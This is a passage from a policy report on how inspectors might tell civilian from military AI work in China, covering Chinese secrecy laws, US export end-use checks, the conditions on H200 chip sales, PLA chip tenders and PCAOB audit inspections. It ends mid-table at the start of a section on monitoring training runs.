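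According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, many Chinese observers believed their country had settled years ago whether commercial AI companies could set their own limits on military use, since nobody there had pretended they could. ChinaTalk also quotes a post on a Taiwanese forum that asks whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare tell the PLA what it could not do with his model. These are opinions rather than actual cases, and they may explain why no comparable Chinese dispute has become public, though secrecy might also explain it.

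The Chinese government also criticised the Pentagon in the American dispute. In March 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that "unrestricted application of AI by the military" could lead to the world of the film *The Terminator*, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. In the remarks Dawn reported, he did not say whether a Chinese company could impose limits like Anthropic's on the PLA.

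The American dispute happened in the open, which is the most useful difference for an inspector. Court filings show what the military asked for, which terms the company rejected and what the government did next. American law allows some secrecy too, since the FBI can order a company to keep quiet about a request for customer records. But Anthropic was free to publicise a dispute over contract terms, whereas a Chinese company could not reveal a request made under the National Intelligence Law.

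### Chinese laws that limit outside inquiry

Chinese law also restricts what other people in China can tell a foreign investigator. Four laws matter most:

| Law | In force | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 12** | June 2021 | Carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations |
| **Data Security Law, Article 36** | September 2021 | Giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval |
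| **Counter-Espionage Law, as revised** | July 2023 | Obtaining or supplying documents and data that concern "national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets |
| **State Secrets Law, as revised** | May 2024 | Leaking state secrets, and now also "work secrets": official information that is not classified but could do harm if released |

Article 36 is the one most likely to affect formal inspections. If American officials asked Alibaba for the records of a training run on its servers in Hangzhou, the company would need Beijing's approval before handing them over. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). But the article does not ban such transfers, and it provides for cooperation under treaties, so the Chinese government could approve inspections under an agreement it had signed. Some Chinese scholars favour mutual checks. It is less clear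 whether a joint inspection body would count as "law enforcement" under the article. Either way, the government would make the decision, so an inspector could not treat a company's refusal to share data as a sign of guilt.

The Counter-Espionage Law is a greater danger to private researchers. The earlier version focused on state secrets and intelligence, while the revised one also covers other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests, without closely defining those interests. Someone in China who collected a supplier's registration records, army tenders and staff biographies from public sources alone might still not know whether the authorities would object. CSET used this kind of evidence to identify the PLA's AI suppliers, but its researchers worked from the United States. The State Secrets Law adds to the uncertainty by giving officials grounds to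 withhold unclassified information.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law creates a legal risk for companies that check their business partners. To comply with an American blacklist, a foreign manufacturer might ask a Chinese supplier whether it has PLA contracts. If the manufacturer then dropped the supplier, the supplier could sue it in a Chinese court for carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on how ministries should enforce the law.

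The best-known action against a due-diligence firm, which investigates companies for clients, came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Later that year the city's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval, so the published penalty was based on statistics rules rather than espionage law. Mintz announced in March 2025 that the authorities had released all five.

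In May 2023 state security officers also raided Capvision, a consultancy that put clients in touch with industry experts. The two raids may have discouraged more inquiries than any statute, because local researchers unsure whether a question is legal know that people at other firms went to jail or lost their jobs after asking similar ones.

### What China asks of foreign buyers

When China is the seller, Beijing asks foreign buyers to prove that their work is civilian. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat.

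Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, an exporter seeking a licence must submit a certificate from the foreign end user, or that user's government, stating who will use the goods and for what. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without Chinese permission, and Chinese officials may check what the exporter and end user have told them. In mid-2025 foreign companies complained that the Commerce Ministry was also asking for production details and customer names, the kind of commercial secrets that make inspections of dual-use technology hard to accept.

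In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader rules. Some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, and would decide case by case on applications linked to the most advanced chips or to research on AI with potential military uses.

That last provision would have required Chinese officials to decide whether a particular AI project was civilian, a judgment many outsiders find difficult to make about Chinese laboratories. A supplier of magnets for a data centre would have had to convince the officials that its customer's research was civilian.

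In November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, Beijing suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. They apply again now unless Beijing has extended the suspension. The suspension did not cover the licences introduced in April 2025.

Beijing has also applied a strict version of these controls to Japan. Lin Jian confirmed at the June 2026 briefing where he objected to the Pentagon's list that China had banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for military use in Japan. The ban also covered any other end user who "could help enhance Japan's military capabilities". That could include a civilian carmaker or a university laboratory if Chinese officials thought its work might eventually benefit the Japanese armed forces. This criterion is at least as broad as the American reasoning that Lin had called overstretched a few minutes earlier.

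Chinese officials therefore already accept that a government may ask a foreign company who its customers are, demand a written promise about use, and treat some civilian firms as military suppliers, but they have not accepted the same questions about Alibaba or DeepSeek. They could reply that foreign buyers choose to apply for Chinese metal, whereas Alibaba never asked the Pentagon for anything. China can also enforce its questions by refusing metal to buyers who don't answer. A foreign inspector would need something comparable to withhold to get answers from a Chinese laboratory.

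## Checks on American chips exported to China

The United States has used its control over exports of American technology to get its officials into Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, sends them to check whether a buyer is genuine and whether goods are where the buyer promised to keep them. These end-use checks are the closest thing to a working system for separating civilian from military use inside China. Since January 2026, BIS has also let some Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running advanced AI models, on condition that it does not go to military users.

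### How a check runs

BIS can check a buyer while officials are deciding whether to allow an export (a pre-license check) or after the goods have arrived (a post-shipment verification). In China, BIS first has to ask the government for a visit. Host-country officials schedule and facilitate it, according to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022).

Checks on American exports in China take place under an understanding that China's Commerce Ministry and the US Commerce Department reached in April 2004. For years before that, Chinese officials had frustrated American teams trying to see where exported computers had gone, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The understanding set procedures for visits and a way for the two sides to consult on other problems, according to an American fact sheet, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions*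 (2004). By October, visits had become more routine, according to Kenneth Juster, then the senior US Commerce official for export controls. BIS (2006) reported that both sides still considered "full implementation" of the understanding essential, which suggests that they had not achieved it.

During the visit, the officials ask to see the goods and records of what happened to them. If both are in order, BIS treats the buyer as genuine. The check fails if the officials cannot find the company at the address on the export documents, if the company cannot produce the goods, or if its paperwork does not account for them. It also fails if the Chinese government never arranges the visit, in which case BIS learns nothing about the company. Because the ministry schedules the visits, a buyer probably has time to hide evidence of a violation.

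### When a check does not happen

BIS puts companies it could not verify on its Unverified List. Exporters can still sell to these companies, but they cannot use licence exceptions, which let some goods ship without a licence. For goods that need no licence, exporters must first get a signed statement from the buyer.

On 7 October 2022 BIS added a deadline and a heavier penalty. If a check does not take place within 60 days of the request, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If the Chinese government's lack of cooperation prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process for adding the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60-day period began at once for companies already on the Unverified List. The committee that decides on Entity List entries can add a company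 by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List the same day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, ShanghaiTech University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also removed nine others after verifying them.

The rule penalises companies for their government's conduct. BIS acknowledged that a company could pose a risk because of "circumstances that may be outside of its own control". Previously, when a ministry ignored a request for a check, it hindered American inspectors more than it harmed Chinese businesses. Under the new rule, a Chinese university could lose access to laboratory equipment if the ministry did not respond. But an organisation added to the Entity List this way could be entirely civilian, so its listing would be evidence that the ministry had not cooperated, not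 that the organisation had links to the PLA.

### How many checks took place

The Chinese government allowed no checks for more than two years before the new policy, according to Kevin Kurland, a Commerce enforcement official. He said in January 2024 that BIS had completed more than 130 in the year after it (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024). By December 2022, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, already saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese Commerce Ministry (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). That month, BIS took 27 organisations off the Unverified List after verifying them and put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List, according to a law-firm alert, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

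The threat probably caused much of this. But the years without checks fell during the pandemic, when China's borders were almost closed, so some visits might have resumed anyway. A threat to cut off trade also works only on a government that still wants the trade. Russia faced the same rule while at war in Ukraine and under heavy sanctions, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

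A hundred and thirty visits is also a small number for an economy of China's size. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026) reported that post-shipment verifications cover less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Checking so few may still deter some diversion, because officials can choose the riskiest shipments. Since August 2025, American law has required BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

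The threat of being added to the Entity List may have weakened. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports both. If Chinese officials concluded that Washington would not use the list, they would have less reason to arrange visits.

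### The conditions on the H200

The H200 rule partly restores the distinction between civilian and military buyers that American officials gave up for advanced chips in 2022. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

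The terms took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications for such chips, and it now considers them case by case if they fall below set limits on computing performance and memory speed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter such as Nvidia must provide:

| Subject | What the exporter must provide |
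|---|---|
| **Military use** | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses or users, and that no such user will have remote access |
| **The buyer's customers** | A description of how the buyer screens its own customers |
| **Remote users** | A list of intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there |
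| **Trained models** | Confirmation that a buyer that rents out computing will not pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS |
| **Physical security** | A description of how the buyer protects the site |
| **Outside testing** | A certificate from an independent American laboratory that has tested chips from each shipment |

BIS also limits the quantity. For each chip model, the total computing performance sold to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

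The laboratory, which must have no stake in the sale, picks a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. This guards against an exporter sending a better chip under the H200's name, but it has little to do with who uses the chips. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, the testing requirement also brings them through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

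Almost everything BIS learns about how the chips are used comes from the buyer, through the exporter. A Chinese cloud company describes its screening and names its customers, and Nvidia forwards the answers to BIS. BIS says it will use "any methods it deems appropriate" to routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, but the rule does not require a visit to the buyer's data centre. An online essay, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, objects that BIS has not explained how it can reliably check Chinese customers' claims or what it would do about a false one. The objection is fair, although BIS can still conduct end-use checks and add companies to the Entity List.

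Read literally, the condition on trained models would require Alibaba to get permission before publishing the weights of a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, because the weights would reach many people it had never named to BIS, possibly including someone in a PLA unit. The rule does not mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether BIS would treat publication as a transfer. If it did, the rule would restrict the most visible way the PLA has obtained civilian AI, but it would also restrict how Chinese laboratories ordinarily release their work.

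### What reached China

Washington approved far more chips than Beijing let in. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had delivered none. Commerce had approved Alibaba to buy a chip that military users are barred from having. A few weeks later, the Pentagon listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company. The two departments use different legal definitions, so both decisions may be lawful, but an inspector could not apply both definitions.

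The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. That would matter because the licence review is the main point at which anyone checks the buyer's claims against other evidence. By July, two other companies and a subsidiary of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE had also received approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. In *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, Quaggin (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress that month that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", and that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler gave Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, so outsiders do not know how many Commerce refused.

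The Chinese government was trying to move the country's companies to domestic chips. It had told data centre operators to buy more than half of their semiconductors from Chinese producers, and by mid-June it had not approved any H200 imports, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). In August it allowed some in, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials licensed imports case by case, and that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside the mainland. Much of this allowance was to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that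 many chips.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In August it had forecast $108 billion in revenue for that quarter, assuming no sales of data centre processors to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne.

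Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to $4,000 per chip, because an H200 costs several times as much. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stock as sold, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, Beijing has done more than any American condition to keep the chips from Chinese users, including military ones.

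American officials still refuse to license Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips for China. Some of these chips may have reached Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries through a loophole. When a congressman asked in July why companies could apparently keep them, Kessler replied that any company without a licence should report its own violation.

### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained language models on advanced American chips in data centres in other countries, according to Bresnick. Since 19 November 2026 anyone who exports or transfers such chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the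 terms. The threshold for "significant" computing equals about 570 chips at the highest performance the H200 rule allows, counted across linked sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS (2026) says that the rule is meant to stop Chinese users from getting around controls on shipments by renting computing in third countries. The rule counts every large Chinese user of a foreign data centre, whether its work is civilian or military. A Chinese game studio and a Chinese missile contractor both count towards the threshold, because both have headquarters in China. The location of a company's headquarters is much easier to check than the purpose of its work, although a company can disguise its ownership. For the H200, by contrast, BIS now asks Chinese buyers to show that their work is civilian.

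### American hardware in PLA tenders

Meanwhile, PLA units have continued to ask for American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, and gave details of three:

| Date | What the unit wanted | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2024** | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not given |
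| **May 2025** | Sixteen Nvidia H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| **July 2025** | A server with Nvidia H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |

A core hour is one processor core working for an hour. The H100 is an earlier relative of the H200, and in May 2025 BIS still presumed that it would refuse applications to sell the H100 to China. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some of the hardware in the hundreds of requests was not under export control.

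These requests do not show whether the units received anything, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how much American hardware the PLA uses. Bresnick sees no sign that American companies supplied the chips and thinks third-party distributors probably did.

No exporter could lawfully certify the May 2025 request under the H200 rule, because the buyer was a PLA laboratory. But a licence does not name a laboratory that buys from a distributor, and an end-use check starts with the buyer the licence names. American officials could find such a sale only indirectly, if a licensed company could not account for all of its chips or a smuggler's records came to light. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary AI servers, which are easy to move.

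The 2024 request raises a different problem because the PLA unit wanted to use American chips without owning any, so the chips could stay in the supplier's building. The H200 rule's conditions on remote users and customer screening are meant to address this. But they depend on the supplier refusing, or at least reporting, a customer it has good commercial reasons to accept, and the PLA could hide its involvement by using a contractor with an ordinary company name.

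### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the danger was small. He said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need Nvidia's products to build up its military. Huang had an interest in the sales and lobbied for them, but his argument has some merit. A commander would be unwise to depend on a foreign supplier that could stop deliveries in a war or might have built a hidden weakness into its chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that many PLA notices specify domestic technology. Some civilian laboratories are also switching to domestic technology, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

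The tenders are strong evidence that the PLA wants at least some of the chips. A laboratory that models infrared signatures doesn't need a guaranteed supply through a war, and it can disconnect the chips from the internet. Sixteen H100s would keep working after an embargo. China also makes too few good chips of its own, which gives PLA units a reason to buy American ones while the shortage lasts. Bresnick cites a forecast that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together would have less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce.

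Huang also leaves out what civilian companies do with the chips. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware, and PLA units have asked for those models by name. The army can avoid American chips in its own systems and still benefit from a model trained on them. Bresnick acknowledges that several military applications, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips, so tighter controls would not stop Chinese military AI altogether.

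### What an inspector can establish

Suppose BIS sends officials to a Chinese internet company that has bought 10,000 H200s, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry lets them in. They can compare the chips' serial numbers with the export records to check whether the company has all the chips it bought at the address it gave. If the company had passed sixteen chips to a PLA laboratory, a full count would reveal this, but a sample might not. Officials who looked for 100 chips chosen at random from the records would have about a 15 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing sixteen, and they would need to look for about 1,700 to have a 95 percent chance. If they came back a year later, they could also see whether the company had moved any chips since.

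Checks make it risky to divert chips in large numbers, because a company that cannot account for 2,000 of its 10,000 chips has no innocent explanation ready. Checks work best for goods whose location reveals their purpose, such as a machine tool in a tractor factory.

The location of an AI chip reveals little about its use. Chips used to train a shopping assistant look the same in their racks as chips used to fine-tune a model to recognise warships. Inspectors could ask for records of what ran on the chips, but the company keeps those records and may need official approval under Chinese law to share them. A customer named in the records might also be a contractor that works for the PLA. Even a perfect inspection would not cover what happens afterwards, when a model trained for civilian customers could be transferred elsewhere as a file.

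The conditions on the H200 concern the work done on the chips, but end-use checks can confirm only where the chips are and who holds them. To learn which job ran on a chip, an inspector would have to measure the computation.

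## American audit inspections of Chinese companies

Besides the export officers who can count a Chinese company's chips, American audit inspectors now read detailed records about some of the same companies. They work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Any firm that audits a company with shares on an American exchange must open its files to the board. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, the written evidence behind its opinion on the company's accounts. They also interview the people who did the audit, but they do not visit the company itself.

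The PCAOB does this in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only ones that refused.

### Why China refused

The PCAOB first tried to inspect mainland audit firms in 2007. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB could not finish the inspection because Chinese authorities withheld or blacked out information it needed.

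Beijing said audit papers might contain state secrets, according to Fortune (2022). It also objected to foreign officials acting alone on its territory. In a December 2021 statement on Gov.cn, China's securities regulator, the CSRC, said it had proposed joint inspections instead several times.

YJ Fischer, who ran international affairs at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, rejected the secrecy argument in a speech in May 2022. Posner reports in *Time Running Out Under the HFCAA* that she said national security information "should not be in auditor's files" and that no other jurisdiction had raised the problem. Li (2022), a Beijing lawyer, republished the whole speech, in which Fischer said the files usually hold ledgers, schedules of transactions, organisation charts, details of owners, and descriptions of the company's internal controls. They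 do not normally include software or anything that would give a reader access to the company's network.

Fischer's list also gives Beijing's objection some support. Audit papers may describe important contracts with customers and suppliers, and auditors often check a company's transactions against its invoices and purchase orders. If the company sold software to the PLA, its auditor's files might show the buyer and the price. An audit inspector could therefore learn more about a company's military customers than an export officer who checks serial numbers, although the PCAOB looks at these records only to judge the auditor.

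### The threat to delist

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the PCAOB would decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing complete inspections. After three consecutive years of obstruction, the SEC would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. (At the end of 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years.) The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in 2021. Estimates of the number of Chinese companies at risk ranged from about 200 to 261, with a combined value of about $1.3 trillion.

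The finding applied to the whole jurisdiction rather than to particular audit firms, so if Beijing kept a single state oil company's papers closed, it also put Alibaba's listing at risk. By refusing access, the Chinese government therefore risked harming all of its American-listed companies, whereas an export officer's failed visit mostly harms the one company the officer meant to see.

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Finance Ministry signed a protocol on inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) says the law probably prompted the deal. The timing supports this. About 13 years of talks without a deadline had produced one failed pilot, and the agreement came within 20 months of the law.

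### How the first inspections worked

The governments did not publish the protocol, reportedly because China asked for secrecy. Their public descriptions of it differed:

| Subject | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of audits** | The PCAOB alone chooses | The two sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" |
| **Documents** | Inspectors see complete papers and can send information to the PCAOB | Chinese officials obtain the papers and hand them over, subject to Chinese data laws |
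| **Interviews** | Inspectors have direct access to audit staff | Chinese officials take part |
| **Sensitive data** | Nothing blacked out; inspectors can view some material under special "view only" procedures | The regulators agree on how to use and protect it |

Beijing also stressed that the terms were reciprocal. According to a state news agency report carried by Xinmin Evening News (2022), either side could inspect audit firms in the other's territory, and the host would help as far as its law allowed.

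More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland audit firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says that neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities influenced the choice or learned of it before the protocol was signed. The staff deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously kept closed to inspectors, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

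The inspectors began with five audits. They then added two more, one at each firm, in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. These additions were a useful test because the firms and the authorities had less time to prepare the files.

The inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong. They requested copies in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The CSRC also arranged for witnesses in the PCAOB's separate investigations to appear on the dates the PCAOB had proposed. According to the PCAOB, the authorities withheld and redacted nothing. Its fact sheet does not mention whether Chinese officials sat in on the interviews, as the CSRC had said they would. If they did, auditors might have been less frank about state-owned clients.

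On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its finding against China and Hong Kong. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, was slightly more cautious, saying in a statement carried by CCH (2022) that the Chinese authorities had kept their commitments "at least in 2022".

The claim of complete access rests on the PCAOB's own account and its own criteria. It is still fairly credible, because the PCAOB's staff chose the files that China had most wanted to protect. But they reviewed only eight audits from two firms, while 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports for 192 companies in the 13 months to the end of 2021.

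### What the inspectors found, and what followed

In May 2023 the PCAOB published inspection results showing "unacceptable rates of deficiencies", according to Caixin's *U.S. Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023). A deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, so the finding does not mean that the companies committed fraud. The PCAOB had said in December 2022 that the number and type of its preliminary findings were normal for a first inspection in a new country.

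A second team went to Hong Kong in 2023 to review the audits of about a dozen companies, among them Tencent Music, Didi and NetEase, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm. In December 2025 it announced sanctions on an American audit firm, in part because the firm had not properly supervised a Chinese firm that had never registered with the board. The PCAOB's right to inspect depends on registration, so it had no right to inspect the Chinese firm, but it could still punish the American firm that had relied on the Chinese firm's work.

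American officials still doubt the arrangement. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor, said that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Atkins wanted to know whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating by our rules".

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side said it would not lower its standards in China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The inspectors were now working on the mainland, whereas in 2022 Beijing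 had kept them in Hong Kong, which the Congressional Research Service thought might let China control what they saw.

### The state companies that left New York

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange. They were the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, Sinopec's subsidiary Shanghai Petrochemical, the metals producer Aluminum Corporation of China, and the insurer China Life. China Eastern Airlines and China Southern Airlines did the same in January 2023.

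Many observers suspected that Beijing was withdrawing its most sensitive companies so that it could open the files of the rest. Intelligize's *Chinese Companies Delist from U.S. Exchange as Audit Conflict Persists* connected departures to the audit dispute. In her May speech, Fischer had proposed that China consider voluntarily delisting companies that were "too sensitive to comply" and bring the others into line. In July the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to sort companies into three groups by the sensitivity of their data, and that those with "secretive" data would have to delist, according to Fox Business' *Beijing plans strategy to avoid US market delistings*. The CSRC replied that it "has not studied" such a system, Reuters reported the next day. Within three weeks the five companies had announced they were leaving.

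The companies gave commercial reasons, saying that their shares traded little in New York compared with Hong Kong and the mainland, and that an American listing brought costs and paperwork. These reasons are plausible, because all seven could still raise money at home, but they do not explain why five of the companies made the same decision on the same day after paying those costs for many years.

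Other evidence counts against a simple trade. Williams (2022) said in *PCAOB Chair Williams Delivers Remarks at CII Fall Conference* that delisting was "not an escape hatch", because inspectors look back at earlier years. China had reportedly offered a trial joint inspection of a state-owned enterprise in August 2020 (Nicodemus, 2020), so it did not regard every such company as off limits. The PCAOB also says that it asked for state-owned enterprises' files in 2022 and got them.

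However, the Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2022 that the first batch included no company managed by the central government, such as one of the big oil companies. The PCAOB's fact sheet did not name the companies. Both accounts could be true if the PCAOB's state-owned examples belonged to local governments, or if its staff added a centrally managed company later.

The most likely explanation combines the two. An American listing brought these companies little benefit, and the prospect of inspection made it even less attractive. Beijing may have encouraged them to leave, but no public document shows that it ordered them to. The two airlines left after the PCAOB had announced full access, when they faced no threat of delisting. Their departure is consistent with either a wish to avoid future inspections or an ordinary decision to save money.

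If Beijing did sort its companies, it seems to have gone by ownership rather than military work. Alibaba and Baidu kept their American listings and came under the new inspections, and the Pentagon later put both on its list of Chinese military companies. The airlines and the insurer that left are not obvious suppliers of military technology. Most of the small private vendors that sell AI to the PLA have probably never had shares in New York, so the audit regime would not have covered them.

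### How far the comparison with AI goes

The audit inspections show that, despite its secrecy laws, Beijing will let American officials choose Chinese files, read them and question the people who wrote them. They are better evidence that inspection is possible than any official statement in favour of it.

Auditors' working papers are easier to open to inspectors than an AI laboratory's records. An outside firm writes them to a common standard so that others can check its reasoning. They cover a company's finances but almost none of its technology. An inspector at an AI laboratory would need to see the technology.

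Governments could instead copy the structure of the audit inspections. Chinese assessors would examine the laboratories, and foreign inspectors would interview the assessors and examine their papers. The foreign inspectors would see far less of the technology this way. They would also depend on the quality of the assessors' work, and the first PCAOB results are not reassuring about that, even though the auditors belonged to international networks and knew that the board wanted to see their files.

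The leverage would be harder to copy. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and the law tied that money to inspection. A PLA institute raises no money in New York, and Beijing has been steering companies towards exchanges at home, which weakens the threat of delisting even for commercial firms. Private AI companies are also less willing to deal with Americans than the audit firms were. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms declined even to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026.

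The biggest difference between audit inspections and inspections under an agreement to limit military AI is the effect of a company leaving. The PCAOB exists to protect people who buy shares on American exchanges. Once PetroChina's shares no longer trade there, the board has little reason to inspect its later audits, so the exit does little harm to the inspection system. Exits would do more harm to a military AI agreement, because the laboratories that most wanted to leave would be the ones that inspectors most needed to see.

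A version of Fischer's proposal might still work for AI if opting out of inspections carried a penalty. China could name the laboratories it wanted closed to inspectors, and the agreement would count all of their computing power as military, whatever they used it for. Ordinary companies could then open their records without exposing the army's. But Beijing would have an incentive to name as few laboratories as possible and keep its most sensitive work inside companies it had declared civilian.

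## What monitoring could show about a declared training run

An export officer can count a Chinese company's chips, and an audit inspector can read about its customers, but neither learns what the chips compute. Suppose a Chinese internet company owns 20,000 advanced AI chips, sells the PLA some logistics software, and plans to train a general-purpose model for online shopping and office work. Suppose also that Washington and Beijing have agreed that developers must declare every training run above a set size and let inspectors verify the declaration. The company declares its run as civilian.

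Inspectors could count the chips, measure the electricity, estimate the total computation, tell training from inference, examine the training data and test the finished model. Some of these checks need little more than a visit, while others exist only as laboratory experiments or designs on paper.

### The size of the run

Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) but achieves only 30 percent of that speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Twenty thousand chips would then need about 193 days to perform 10^26 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so this site would draw about 20 megawatts.

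Suppose a PLA institute downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it on military data, using sixteen of the same chips for 30 days. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025.

| | Civilian run | Military adaptation |
|---|---|---|
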